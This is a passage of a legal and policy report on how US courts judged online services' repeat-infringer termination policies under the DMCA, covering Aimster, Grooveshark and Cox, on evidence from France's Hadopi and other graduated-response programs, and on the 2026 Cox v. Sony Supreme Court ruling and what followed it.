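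The Seventh Circuit agreed in *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation* (2003). Judge Richard Posner wrote that a service "must do what it can reasonably be asked to do" about repeat infringers. Aimster had instead used copyrighted songs as examples in its tutorial, and by teaching people to encrypt their transfers it had "disabled itself from doing anything to prevent infringement." The court was reviewing a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until trial, so it was judging who would probably win.

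This can be reconciled with *CCBill*, which allows a service not to look for infringement. CWIE could still act when an owner sent it a proper notice, whereas Aimster could not connect any complaint to a user, even a proper one.

Posner called privacy a social benefit and said that a provider does not become liable merely by offering encrypted messages. But Aimster had no evidence that hiding the transfers from itself added important value for users or saved significant cost. Posner was discussing secondary liability, and he did not say what section 512(i) would require of an encrypted service with a legitimate purpose.

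### Grooveshark's single strike

Escape Media ran Grooveshark, a streaming site where users uploaded the music. Its rule sounds stricter than almost any other, because users could no longer upload after one infringement notice. Escape also promised in its terms of service to close the account of anyone who kept infringing, but it never did.

In *Capitol Records, LLC v. Escape Media Group, Inc.* (2015), Judge Alison Nathan of the Southern District of New York denied Escape the safe harbor for three reasons and said that each would have been enough alone.

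- Escape kept no adequate records of repeat infringement. Its database of deleted files did not separate copyright removals from other deletions. Escape had argued that it did not need to look for repeat infringers, because everyone lost the ability to upload after one notice.
- It hid copies from copyright owners. Grooveshark grouped the files of each song and displayed only one. When a notice removed that file, another took its place, and the owner had to send a new notice. The record company's expert compared this to a Pez dispenser, the toy that pushes up a new candy each time someone takes one.
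- It did not terminate anyone. A user who could no longer upload could still log in and listen. Nathan gave "termination" its ordinary meaning, and noted that elsewhere in section 512 Congress had distinguished closing an account from disabling access to material.

Nathan then assumed, for the sake of argument, that an upload ban counted as termination. Escape had not imposed upload bans consistently either. It handled most removals through "DMCA Lite," its procedure for supposedly defective notices, which carried no penalty for the user. Yet Escape had found and removed the files, so the notices must have been of some use.

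The clearest evidence that the one-strike rule failed is that 1,609 users received a notice about something they had uploaded after an earlier notice, which the rule should have prevented. The rule did not necessarily fail for all 21,044 users with more than one notice, because many of those notices may have concerned files uploaded before the user's first strike. But these users had supplied 35 percent of the uploads in the active music library, so the site would have lost a large part of its catalog if it had removed them and their files.

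Escape replied that the 1,609 users were only 4.2 percent of its recorded infringers and that it would probably catch them after the next notice. That error rate might have been forgivable if Escape had been trying to find its mistakes, but it had no process for doing so.

The court accepted that Escape had adopted a repeat-infringer policy but faulted how the company applied it. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, oversimplifies this a little in its commentary *A Failure to Take Responsibility* when it blames Grooveshark's "lack of a repeat infringer policy." A month after the ruling, Escape agreed to shut Grooveshark down. Proskauer's *Digital Music Provider Grooveshark Dismantled in Major Victory for Music Recording Industry* reports that this was part of a settlement with other record companies, which also required Escape to pay $50 million. Escape had faced up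 to $736 million in damages in their lawsuit.

### Cox's thirteen steps

Cox, the internet provider that BMG sued in 2014, had the most elaborate policy. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit described each step.

| Notice | What Cox did | How the subscriber regained full service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | No interruption |
| 2 to 7 | Sent a warning email each time | No interruption |
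| 8 and 9 | Limited the connection to a single page with a warning | Clicked to acknowledge it |
| 10 and 11 | Suspended the service | Called a technician, who explained the suspension and advised removing the material |
| 12 | Suspended the service | Spoke to a specialized technician, who gave another warning |
| 13 | Suspended the service and considered termination | Depended on Cox, which never terminated anyone automatically |

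Few Cox subscribers were likely to accumulate enough notices to be considered for termination. Cox counted at most one notice per subscriber per day and capped how many it would process from any one sender in a day. It also reset the count after six months, so someone who received exactly two notices a month would reach twelve, go back to zero, and never be considered for termination.

Cox also ignored its largest known source of complaints about BMG's music. Rightscorp, the firm that monitored file sharing for BMG, included in each notice an offer to settle the claim for $20 or $30. Cox said it would process the notices only if Rightscorp removed the offers. Rightscorp refused, and in the fall of 2011 Cox began deleting its messages unread. A provider can reasonably object to passing on demands for money, but Cox never considered removing the offers itself and telling subscribers about the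 allegations another way.

The court did not criticize the number of steps. It said that providers need flexibility and that deciding when to cut off someone's internet access can be difficult. Cox lost the safe harbor because of its conduct at the last step.

In 2009, Jason Zabek, who managed Cox's abuse team, told his staff that they could reactivate customers after terminating them for copyright violations and then restart the count. He called this an "unwritten semi-policy." He thought the termination had already "fulfilled the obligation of the DMCA safe harbor," and that reactivation would let Cox collect a few more weeks of payments. Another email read "DMCA = reactivate." From the start of the period covered by the lawsuit until September 2012, Cox reactivated every subscriber it terminated for infringement.

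That month, a Cox employee told a new colleague that "we now terminate, for real," but terminations almost stopped. Cox had been terminating, and then reactivating, an average of 15.5 subscribers a month. Between September 2012 and the end of October 2014, it terminated 21 in total, compared with about 400 at the old rate.

At least 17 of the 21 terminated subscribers had failed to pay on time or had used too much bandwidth. Cox offered no evidence that it terminated the other four for copyright infringement. Even if it did, Cox issued more than 500,000 warning emails and temporary suspensions to alleged infringers in the same period, or more than 125,000 for each of those four terminations.

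The company's emails also show that Cox avoided terminating customers to keep their revenue. Cox had given one customer an "absolute last chance" to remove all file-sharing software. When another complaint arrived, a manager ordered one more suspension instead of termination, noting that the customer paid more than $400 a month and that "every terminated Customer becomes lost revenue."

Cox argued that there were only four such cases and that courts should forgive occasional lapses. The judges replied that four was a significant number because Cox could point to at most four relevant terminations. Cox also argued that it had spared these customers because the circumstances were not "appropriate" for termination, but it could not identify any criteria its employees had used to decide that. The court concluded that Cox had "essentially" no policy. It ordered a new trial on BMG's $25 million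 award because of an error in the jury instructions, but did not restore Cox's safe harbor.

### Does the pattern hold?

In *A Mixed Result for Cox in the Fourth Circuit* (2018), Annemarie Bridy described Cox's failure as one of implementation rather than design. Copyright owners had argued for years that three strikes should be the limit, but the court did not adopt any limit. Bridy's description fits the other cases fairly well. Judges excused blanks in CCBill's log and a handful of infringers whom Lange missed, and they did not object to Cox's twelve chances, but they did not excuse a company that failed to follow its own policy.

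*Escape Media* shows that a policy's design still matters somewhat. Even if Escape had enforced its upload ban perfectly, Nathan would have denied it the safe harbor, because the policy had to end in termination. Oddly, a service can lose its protection for banning uploads after one notice but might keep it if it lets users continue through twelve. This is probably because Congress wanted users to fear losing access altogether, and an upload ban does not threaten a listener with that.

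*Motherless* is harder to fit into the pattern. If Lange's policy was to close accounts after two notices, he did not follow it for Kristy7187. The majority avoided this problem by treating his policy as a matter of judgment, but it is hard to prove that someone violated a policy like that. Cox had a numbered procedure, and its managers recorded their reasons for ignoring it, which gave BMG most of its evidence. The contrast might lead lawyers to advise other services to put less in writing.

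That would be risky advice, because the service has to prove that it qualifies for the safe harbor, and both Cox and Escape lost partly because they could not produce evidence of enforcement. Lange at least had an estimate of more than a thousand terminations, but it was his own, and the court asked for much less evidence about users who had escaped termination. Rawlinson was right to criticize the majority for giving Lange the benefit of gaps in records that he was responsible for keeping.

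A broader objection is that such vague standards encourage services to remove too many users or too few. A service that does not know how many lapses in enforcement a court will forgive has a reason to terminate users too readily. Bridy reports that some outside groups that filed briefs in *Cox* feared a stricter ruling would push providers toward "draconian" terminations. The cost of litigation adds to the pressure. Goldman noted on his blog that Motherless had spent seven years in court against Ventura, which never sent it a notice, and that the judges still refused to make Ventura pay Motherless's legal fees.

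We can learn very little from these cases about how often services terminated users by mistake. In all of them, the dispute over the safe harbor was between a copyright owner and a service, and no court considered a terminated user's complaint that the service had made a mistake. In *Motherless*, the court even counted all of Lange's estimated terminations in his favor, although he had made them for "possible" infringement, and it did not ask how many of those users had really infringed.

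The law's vague wording was probably not the main cause of Cox's lax enforcement, though it left room for Zabek's theory that a brief termination was enough. Neglect is easier to document. Cox applied a strict three-strike termination policy to customers who used excessive bandwidth, so it knew how to enforce a limit when it wanted to.

A fixed number of strikes would not have prevented this either, since Cox already had one. A more helpful rule would require a service to record its notices, terminations, and reasons for keeping a customer who has reached the limit. The Ninth Circuit said a logbook of infringers would be good evidence of a reasonable policy, but it declined to require one. The burden on a site as small as Motherless would have been modest, because Lange was already saving every notice.

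## Did the threat of disconnection reduce infringement?

Congress wanted infringers to face a "realistic threat" of losing access because it would deter them. Courts checked whether services had carried out their policies, but not whether the policies reduced infringement. The best evidence comes from graduated response programs, in which an internet provider or a public agency sends a subscriber a series of warnings with a penalty at the end. Several countries started such programs between 2009 and 2013.

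### France's three strikes

France had the most ambitious program. Parliament passed the Hadopi law, named after the agency it created, in May 2009. Under the first version, the agency could cut off a subscriber's internet access for up to a year, and the culture minister suggested there would be 1,000 disconnections a day. France's Constitutional Council objected that only a judge should have that power, so Parliament amended the law, which took effect that October.

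The first warnings went out in September 2010. Copyright owners' representatives watched peer-to-peer networks such as BitTorrent and reported IP addresses to the agency, which emailed the subscribers. After another report within six months, the agency could send a second email and a registered letter. After a third report within a year of the second warning, it could refer the case to prosecutors. A judge could then impose a fine of up to €1,500 and suspend the subscriber's access.

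*Evaluating Graduated Response* (Giblin, 2014), a law professor's review of programs in seven countries, reports that by the end of July 2013, Hadopi had sent 2,004,847 first warnings and 201,288 second warnings, and had opened 710 investigations. Only four cases had gone to trial by September. In the first, the court fined a man €150 over a Rihanna song, although his then-wife had admitted using the connection to download songs. He had reportedly disconnected his own internet after the second warning. Another court found a subscriber guilty but imposed no penalty, and a third acquitted a subscriber because the notice had gone out too late.

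In the fourth case, the defendant didn't appear, and the court fined him €600 and ordered his internet access suspended for 15 days. This was the only suspension a court had ordered, and Giblin reports that it was not going to take effect. Hadopi's own three-year report counted one disconnection, according to a post on the London School of Economics blogs, but the true number was probably zero.

France gave up on disconnection in 2013. A new government had asked Pierre Lescure, a former television executive, to review the law, and in May he concluded that it had not achieved its aims. It might have reduced peer-to-peer infringement somewhat, but users had moved to other illegal sources rather than to legal ones. On July 8, the government abolished suspension for subscribers who had failed to secure their connection against infringement, which was the charge in all four trials. It said suspension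 was no longer an appropriate penalty and that it would concentrate on commercial piracy. A judge could still, on paper, suspend someone proven to have infringed, but in practice only the fine remained. An official answer to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, described it as the only sanction in force.

Hadopi kept sending warnings after the threat of disconnection ended. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Survey shows French graduated response fights online copyright infringement efficiently* (2018) reports that by October 2017 Hadopi had sent about 9.4 million warnings and referred 2,146 cases to prosecutors. Courts had handed down 189 sentences, about one for every 50,000 warnings. Fines ranged from €50 to €1,000 in the cases that the French Ministry of Culture listed in 2015.

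### Did the French law increase music sales?

*The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known evidence that the law worked. It compares the four major record labels' weekly iTunes sales in France with those in the United Kingdom, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium from July 2008 to May 2011. French sales followed the same trend as sales in the other five countries until March 2009, then pulled ahead just as French Google searches for "Hadopi" jumped, and stayed ahead for two years. The paper estimates that the law raised French sales by 22.5 percent for songs and about 25 percent for albums. The labels sold about 491,000 songs a week, compared with the 401,000 they would have sold without the law.

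If the law had turned pirates into customers, sales should have risen most in the genres that people pirated most. The estimated increases fit this pattern, at 30 percent for rap and hip hop, 17 percent for rock and pop, and 7 percent for a group that included classical and jazz. But the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an equal increase in every genre.

Le Monde suggested that the French had simply become keener on iPhones, whose owners buy from iTunes. The authors replied that ownership of Apple devices had grown about as fast in France as the average for the other countries, and fastest in Spain, where iTunes sales did not rise noticeably relative to the other countries. That seems a good answer. The authors disclosed that the IFPI, the recording industry's international trade body, had paid Danaher to present the results and write a non-technical version, though they did the research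 independently.

Giblin objects that the French recorded music market as a whole kept shrinking, by 2.7 percent in 2011 and 2.9 percent in 2012, compared with 1 percent in 2009 and 3.1 percent in 2010. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the increase in iTunes sales began in early 2009. Giblin's "before" years therefore already include it, and a lasting increase that year would not make the market grow faster in 2011. Digital sales were also only a fifth of French music sales.

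Sales rose in March 2009, before Parliament had passed the law and 18 months before the agency sent its first warning. By the end of the data, nobody had received a third notice or a penalty. If the threat of disconnection increased sales, it did so through news coverage. The paper acknowledges that it cannot separate fear of the penalty from the education and promotion that came with the law.

### Did it deter people from file sharing?

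For *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates*, Arnold, Darmon and colleagues (2014) surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 French internet users about piracy in May 2012. About 22 percent downloaded illegally from peer-to-peer networks, which Hadopi monitored, and 30 percent used illegal sources that it did not monitor, such as direct download sites. Many did both. On average, respondents put the chance of getting caught at 36 percent.

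There was no comparison country, so the study compared people who thought the risk of getting caught was high with people who thought it was low. But experienced pirates may have learned that the risk is low, in which case their piracy explains their belief. To correct for this, the study used a common misunderstanding. Some respondents wrongly thought that Hadopi monitored people who swapped files on hard drives, and they also tended to overestimate the risk of getting caught online. With this correction, the perceived risk had no detectable effect on whether people used peer-to-peer networks or how often. Even without it, a ten-percentage-point increase in perceived risk was associated with only a one-point drop in the chance that someone used them.

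The authors' explanation is that the first strike is free. In their model, which simplifies the law to one warning followed by a fine, a person chooses how much of their music and film, c, to take from the monitored network. Let u(c) be the benefit they get from that choice, N the benefit of avoiding the network, r the rate at which they discount the future, and p(c) the rate at which they expect to be caught. For someone who plans to stop after the warning, the gain from pirating in the meantime is:

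(u(c) − N) / (r + p(c))

A higher risk makes this fraction smaller but can never make it negative. Anyone who would enjoy pirating at all should therefore start, though perhaps on a smaller scale. After the warning, getting caught again brings a fine, F, and the top of the fraction becomes u(c) − N − p(c)F. A big enough fine would make this negative, and the person would stop.

The model predicts that a higher perceived risk will at least reduce how much people pirate. The survey showed a small effect in that direction, but it was not statistically significant. *Digital Piracy Under a Graduated Response Policy* presents a related model in which more detection can even increase piracy, and only heavier punishment reliably reduces it. Under Cox's thirteen steps, the period before punishment would have been very long.

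Arnold and colleagues also found that people with many pirates among their friends tended to replace peer-to-peer networks with sources that Hadopi did not monitor. According to Giblin, an earlier survey of 2,000 internet users in Brittany by Dejean, Penard and Suire (2010) found that infringement had risen by 3 percent overall by late 2009, as people moved to streaming sites and file-hosting services.

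### How both French results could be true

Arnold and colleagues doubt that the law scared people into buying from iTunes, and think it more likely that public education about copyright raised sales. The agency's campaign began in the middle of 2010, too late to have started the rise. But the parliamentary debate put piracy in the news for months, which may have informed people as well as frightened them.

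The two studies also measured different things. A person can buy a few more songs and still pirate as many films as before. By Danaher and colleagues' figures, the extra sales were worth at most €13.8 million a year. A modest number of cautious customers could have produced that increase while habitual pirates changed nothing or moved to another source. *La réponse graduée de l'Hadopi a-t-elle eu des effets sur le piratage*, a later survey study by Darmon, Dejean and Pénard, found that the agency affected music differently from films and series.

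People may also have been nervous in 2009, when the minister was talking about 1,000 disconnections a day, and less so by 2012, after seeing none. The French lead in iTunes sales seems to narrow toward the end of the data, although the change is not statistically significant. A fear that affected everyone in France equally would also not appear in the survey, because it could only detect differences between people who saw the risk differently.

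I would put more weight on the sales study for what happened in 2009 and on the survey for what pirates were doing by 2012. We can't learn much from either about people who had received a warning. Only 3.6 percent of the survey's respondents, about 72 people, had received one.

### New Zealand and the other programs

New Zealand's first attempt, in 2008, borrowed the American wording and would have required internet providers to "adopt and reasonably implement" a policy of terminating repeat infringers' accounts. Critics complained that the law covered libraries and schools and lacked due process, and the government withdrew it before it took effect.

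The replacement, in force from September 2011, uses three notices from the same copyright owner or agent: a detection notice, a warning notice and an enforcement notice. An infringement within 28 days of an earlier one need not lead to another notice, which gives the subscriber time to stop. The first two notices expire after nine months. After the third, the owner can ask the Copyright Tribunal to order a payment of up to NZ$15,000. The law also allows disconnection, but the government did not bring that part into force during the period Giblin covers.

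Copyright owners had to pay the provider up to NZ$25 for each notice. The film industry considered this too expensive and sent none. The recording industry sent 2,766 in the first eight months. By August 2013 the tribunal had decided 13 cases, and the sums it added to deter further infringement ranged from nothing to NZ$600.

File sharing seems to have fallen sharply after the law took effect. Researchers at Waikato University measured traffic at one New Zealand internet provider, and Giblin reports that both peer-to-peer traffic and the number of people using it fell by at least half. A year later, traffic had recovered somewhat but was still well below its old level. Very few people had received a notice, so the quick drop suggests that people reacted to the law itself.

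Some file sharers may have hidden their activity instead of stopping. The researchers also found a large increase in encrypted web traffic, and suspected that people were renting seedboxes, which are computers abroad that share files for users and let them download the files over an encrypted connection. In the first study, the increase in tools that could help users get around the law was smaller than the drop in file sharing, so file sharing may really have fallen. But the researchers had data from one company and no comparison country, and warned that they had found only a correlation.

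Disconnection did not become routine in any of the programs Giblin reviewed. Britain's program had not started. The table covers the other six, mostly with her figures.

| Program | Warnings | Disconnections from the internet |
|---|---|---|
| France | 2.2 million by July 2013 | One order, which was not going to take effect |
| New Zealand | 2,766 notices by April 2012 | None, because that part of the law was not in force |
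| South Korea | 468,446 warnings and takedown notices by the end of 2012 | None, but many suspended accounts on other services |
| Taiwan | Unknown | None reported |
| Ireland (the provider Eircom) | 29,000 letters by December 2011 | About 100 customers reached the stage of a one-week suspension; Eircom said none lasted longer |
| United States | More than 1.3 million by its first progress report | None |

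South Korea's program is the closest to an account ban by an AI provider, since it suspended people from services such as file hosts without cutting off their internet access. The IFPI credited the program with helping the country's music market grow by 65 percent between 2007 and 2011. But South Korea had also introduced several other measures against piracy, legal services were spreading, and Korean pop music was becoming very popular, and nobody separated the program's effect from the effects of these other changes.

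Giblin concludes that the evidence for reduced infringement is "extraordinarily thin." She is especially critical of the figures Hadopi published about itself, which put the fall in French peer-to-peer use at 17 or 29 percent and the fall in illegal sharing at 43 or 66 percent. All four came from organizations allied with copyright owners, and none had published its methods. The head of the group behind the highest figure also claimed that nobody had downloaded a single French film between May and December 2011.

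### The Copyright Alert System

The American program was a private agreement between the film and music industries and five large internet providers. It ran from February 2013 to January 2017 and covered only peer-to-peer file sharing. The first alerts were educational, and later ones required the subscriber to acknowledge them and promise to stop. After five or six alerts, the provider had to impose a "mitigation measure," such as a slower connection, unless the subscriber won an independent review. Requesting a review cost $35. The count restarted after 12 months without a new allegation.

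Under the agreement, a provider had to warn persistent infringers that they might lose their internet access, but the system never disconnected anyone. *In US, New Tactics To Combat Online Copyright Infringement*, Seidenberg's 2017 report on the system's closure, quotes Bridy, the law professor who had analyzed Cox's defeat, who blamed the lack of disconnections for the system's "little deterrent value." Another law professor, James Grimmelmann, had seen no evidence that the system did anything useful. Bridy's explanation is plausible, but there was no version of the program that disconnected people to compare it with.

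The Motion Picture Association of America, which had helped create the system, gave a mixed verdict. According to PC Gamer's *Internet service providers will no longer send copyright alerts in the US*, its general counsel, Steven Fabrizio, said that the alerts had led a "significant number" of users to stop, but that the program was unsuited to the "hardcore repeat infringer problem." He blamed repeat infringers for most of the remaining problem, and said that Americans had downloaded 981 million films and television shows from peer-to-peer networks in the previous year. ETCentric's *Media Industry Opts to Pull the Plug on Copyright Alert System* reports that he concluded internet providers had to deal with these users under their repeat-infringer policies.

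Fabrizio's distinction between casual and hardcore users makes sense, but he had an interest in drawing it. The film industry wanted providers to terminate more subscribers, and arguing that warnings had done all they could helped its case. He gave no figures for how many people had stopped infringing or how many of the downloads came from the hardcore group.

### Why silence after a warning proves little

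Supporters of these programs often rely on the share of warned users who never receive another warning. New Zealand's recording industry reported that as many as 95 percent of Hadopi's first notices led to no second one. In the United States, CCI, which ran the Copyright Alert System, said in 2014 that more than 70 percent of its alerts had been at the first stages and under 3 percent at the last. Cox has made a similar argument in court about its own warned subscribers, and an AI provider could easily produce the same kind of statistic.

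A user who is not detected again may have stopped infringing. But they may also have started hiding their IP address, switched to a source that nobody monitors, changed internet providers, or carried on as before without being noticed.

Giblin shows how much that last possibility could explain. Copyright owners had sent Hadopi more than 18 million allegations by July 2011, and the agency acted on only a small share of them. Arnold and colleagues note that the agency had to monitor at random and could not target people it had already warned. For illustration, Giblin assumes that an infringer has a 12 percent chance of getting a notice in a given period. If nobody changed their behavior, 12 percent of those with a first notice would get a second, and the other 88 percent would seem to have stopped infringing.

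Second notices also came at least five months after the first, so Giblin compares the second notices sent by July 2013 with the 1,599,847 first notices sent by February. If the warnings had no effect, 12 percent of those first notices, or 191,982, should have been followed by a second. Hadopi actually sent 201,288 second notices.

This calculation does not show that the warnings failed. The result depends entirely on the 12 percent figure, which is a rough guess. The calculation also treats all infringers alike, whereas heavy users, like the man with the Rihanna song who had attracted almost 150 reports, are more likely to be caught both times. People with a first notice should therefore have had a higher than average chance of a second, so the warnings may have had some effect. Giblin is still right that a large drop from first to second notices would occur even if the warnings had no effect,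 so the drop alone is not evidence that they worked.

The American figures have the same problem. Suppose every alert had a 40 percent chance of leading to another, whatever the subscriber did. Then 84 percent of alerts would be a subscriber's first or second, and under 3 percent would be a fifth or later, much like the pattern CCI reported.

Cox's records are even less reliable for identifying subscribers who stopped infringing. Cox ignored Rightscorp's notices, so a subscriber could keep sharing BMG's songs every day without adding to Cox's count of notices.

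A better test would compare warned infringers with similar people who got no warning. Hadopi may have been well placed to do this, since it left so many allegations unanswered. It could have chosen at random which allegations to act on, then checked whether the people it didn't warn were reported again more often. This would still miss people who had switched to an unmonitored source, but it would separate the effect of the warning from luck.

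### Legal streaming as a rival explanation

Piracy may also have fallen because paying became easier. Spotify opened to everyone in France in early 2010, a few months before the first warnings, and the French service Deezer was growing quickly. French revenue from music subscriptions rose by more than 90 percent in the first eleven months of 2011. In New Zealand, the number of licensed digital music services doubled shortly after the law changed. Giblin points out that the copyright owners' studies do not seem to have accounted for these changes, and neither did the Waikato study.

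Streaming is a less likely explanation for the iTunes result. Spotify opened to the general public in France almost a year after sales began to rise, and streaming is more likely to draw customers away from iTunes than toward it. In later years, the warnings and the new services grew together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

### Casual users and persistent ones

Most of this research is about how publicity and warnings affected the general public. The results are mixed, but some people likely infringed less, at least for a while. They were probably the people least attached to piracy: those who bought music anyway, hadn't realized anyone was watching, or didn't know how to hide.

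None of these studies measured how termination itself affects persistent infringers, and they could hardly have done so, because the programs disconnected almost nobody. Eircom's customers came closest to termination, but Giblin found no evidence on whether the Irish program reduced infringement or on what suspended customers did once their access was restored. Cox could have supplied some evidence if it had not reactivated the subscribers it terminated.

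The nearest substitute is evidence from 2003 and 2004, when the American recording industry sued individual file sharers for large sums. Arnold and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Bhattacharjee and others, which found that the lawsuits affected people who shared many files much more than people who shared few. A serious, well-publicized penalty can evidently deter heavy users. But these users had reason to think that the industry would sue them first, and a lawsuit could cost far more than an internet subscription. Danaher and colleagues add that a substantial amount of illegal content was still available after the lawsuits.

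## What legal pressure makes a service remove repeat offenders?

A service loses money when it terminates a paying customer. The safe harbor protects it from liability for its users' infringement, so it has a financial reason to accept that loss only if a court might otherwise make it pay for what they do. In a lawsuit that record labels brought against Cox, that liability reached $1 billion. In March 2026, the Supreme Court removed most of this risk for internet providers.

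### The $1 billion verdict

In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other labels sent Cox more than 163,000 infringement notices after their agent, MarkMonitor, found subscribers' IP addresses on BitTorrent. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) reports that Cox terminated 32 subscribers for alleged repeat infringement in those two years, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

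The labels sued in 2018. Cox could not use the safe harbor because the courts in *BMG v. Cox* had already found that Cox lacked a reasonable repeat-infringer policy. After a 12-day trial, a jury found Cox liable for contributory and vicarious infringement and awarded just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, or $1 billion in total.

That works out to about $6,100 per notice. A subscriber paying $100 a month would take about five years to bring in that much, so a provider that expected such verdicts would have a strong financial reason to terminate repeat infringers, even if it didn't care about copyright.

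In 2024, the Fourth Circuit threw out the vicarious liability half of the verdict. Vicarious liability requires a direct profit from infringement, and Cox charged a flat monthly fee regardless of what its subscribers did online. The labels had pointed out that subscribers with 20 or more notices paid more for extra data, but the court replied that people also buy fast connections for legal streaming and video games.

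The Fourth Circuit upheld the finding of contributory infringement. Cox had traced repeat infringement to specific subscribers and kept serving them to protect its revenue, although it believed they would keep infringing. The court ordered a new trial on damages, and both sides appealed. The Supreme Court agreed to hear only Cox's appeal, which left the ruling on vicarious liability in place.

### What the Supreme Court decided

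All nine justices ruled for Cox on March 25, 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent in two ways.

One is to show inducement, which means actively encouraging infringement through specific acts. The Court's example was Grokster, a file-sharing company that promoted its software as a tool for infringement. The other is to show that the provider tailored its service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial or commercially significant legal use. The Court held in 1984 that Sony's Betamax video recorder had such a use, because people could record a program and watch it later.

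Cox had done neither. It sold general internet access, and knowing that some subscribers would infringe was not enough to make it liable. The Court also noted that Cox had discouraged infringement with warnings, suspensions and terminations. These measures were part of the half-hearted policy that had disqualified Cox from the safe harbor, but they helped it win without that protection.

The labels argued that the safe harbors would have no effect if providers faced no liability for keeping repeat infringers. Thomas answered, citing section 512(l), that the DMCA only creates defenses. His answer is sound but incomplete. A defense does not prove that liability exists, but Congress wrote the safe harbors as one side of a bargain, which makes little sense if providers had no liability to fear. According to Nova Southeastern University's *Supreme Court Sends DMCA Safe Harbor to the Dustbin*,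 Cox's own lawyer agreed at oral argument that the provision would not "do anything at all."

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting secondary liability to two forms. She would have kept a third, aiding and abetting, for a provider that helps a user infringe and intends the infringement to succeed. She wrote that under the majority's rule, internet providers "no longer face any realistic probability of secondary liability," whatever they know about their users, and that Cox was free to abandon its policy. The "realistic threat" to subscribers that the committees described had depended on providers facing a real risk of liability.

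Sotomayor thought Cox lacked the necessary intent because it could not tell from notices about a shared connection, such as a family's, who was infringing. An AI provider that can read a user's requests could not make this argument as easily.

Ochoa criticizes the majority for treating a service like a product. Sony sold its video recorders and had no further contact with the buyers, so it could not know which of them would infringe. A service provider deals with its customers continuously and can stop serving a customer once it learns what that customer is doing. This is a good objection, and it would apply even more strongly to a company that runs an AI model, which produces a new response to every request. But Ochoa also thinks that losing internet access is a disproportionate penalty for alleged infringement, and would have preferred Sotomayor's approach.

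### What changed after the ruling

The lawsuits against internet providers collapsed quickly. On April 6, the Supreme Court vacated a judgment against Grande Communications, a Texas provider. Music Business Worldwide's *After Cox ruling, record labels offer to walk away* reports that a jury had ordered Grande to pay $46.8 million over 1,403 recordings. An appeals court upheld Grande's liability in 2024 but ordered a new trial on damages. In July 2026, the labels said they would no longer pursue the merits. Grande still wanted a formal win, partly to recover about $4 million it said it had spent on a bond during the appeal.

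Later in April, the labels dropped their suits against Verizon and Altice and agreed never to refile them. TorrentFreak's *Record Labels Drop Piracy Lawsuits Against Altice and Verizon* puts the possible damages at more than $2.6 billion for Verizon and $1.6 billion for Altice. The labels had accused Verizon of keeping more than 500 subscribers who had each received over 100 notices. Grande's sister company RCN has since asked a court to dismiss the labels' 2019 suit against it. RCN says this is the only remaining case of its kind against a US internet provider, according to Van der Sar's *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit*.

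There is much less evidence about what services now do with repeat infringers. The clearest change is in Google's defense against a lawsuit by textbook publishers over advertisements for counterfeit books. In April 2026, Google withdrew its safe-harbor defense because of the ruling. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Cox’ Pivot Moots Publishers’ Discovery Ask, Court Says* (2026), a judge then found that the publishers no longer needed to see DMCA notices from other copyright owners.

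This shows that a defendant can now avoid some scrutiny of its enforcement by giving up a safe-harbor defense it no longer needs, though Google may still be terminating repeat infringers. Enforcement could become harder to study, since that defense was one reason courts examined Cox's and Escape's internal records.

Lawyers mostly expect services to keep their policies. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* (2026) predicts that most will follow the DMCA's requirements as an additional layer of protection. In Bloomberg Law's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners*, Suzanne Hengl of the law firm Baker Botts said she did not expect a "material shift" in enforcement. These are predictions, and a service could keep its written policy but enforce it less. Comparing the number of terminations before and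 after March 2026 would provide better evidence.

### Why hosts still have a reason to comply

Hosts have more to lose than conduits because they store the infringing files. Ochoa explains that a host can be directly liable for its own role in the infringement and also vicariously liable, and that neither kind of liability requires knowledge or intent. The safe harbor protects a host against both. Most courts also treat the power to close an account as enough control for vicarious liability, so the remaining dispute is often over whether the host profited directly. A site that sells advertising next to infringing videos may find it harder than Cox did to deny that it profited directly.

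The television provider DISH won a judgment of nearly $42 million against Virtual Systems, a Ukrainian hosting company that had advertised "DMCA Ignored" services, after the company failed to appear in court. DISH had accused it of ignoring more than 500 notices. Van der Sar reports in *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment* that a federal judge later refused to reopen the case because *Cox* had not changed vicarious liability. The judge never had to test the vicarious liability claim against a real defense.

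Some courts may also read *Cox* narrowly. Six days after the ruling, a California court let a photographer's company proceed with its claims against Twitter, now X. The company said it had sent more than 100 notices and that Twitter had done nothing. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) explains that the court distinguished the case because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. The court had to assume that the allegations were true, and its reasoning may not survive an appeal. Ochoa reads *Cox* to mean that even knowing about specific infringing files does not amount to inducement unless the service also promotes infringement.

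If the narrower reading prevails, a host has good reason to answer the notices it receives and keep some policy, but not necessarily a strict one. Music publishers also sued X, and the two sides ended that case in July, according to *X, Music Publishers Dismiss Induced Infringement Claims In Wake Of Cox* (Mealey's, 2026).

### The response in Congress

Shira Perlmutter, the head of the U.S. Copyright Office, called the Court's brief treatment of decades of law "shocking." She told a Senate hearing on May 12 that it had left "a bit of a hole in the law," according to *Can Congress Fill the Cox v. Sony-Sized Hole in Copyright Law?* (Donaldson, 2026). She suggested that Congress could write contributory infringement into the statute, address online services directly, or allow no-fault injunctions, which are court orders that require a service to act without finding it liable.

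The Congressional Research Service adds that Congress could make some of the DMCA's conditions mandatory. This would turn section 512(i) from a condition of protection into a duty. A House subcommittee held a hearing on copyright and the internet on June 30, and members of both chambers have introduced bills on piracy. But Law360's *Bipartisan Legislation Floated To Fight Foreign-Website Piracy* describes bills that would let courts order internet providers to block foreign sites, without requiring providers to terminate any subscriber.

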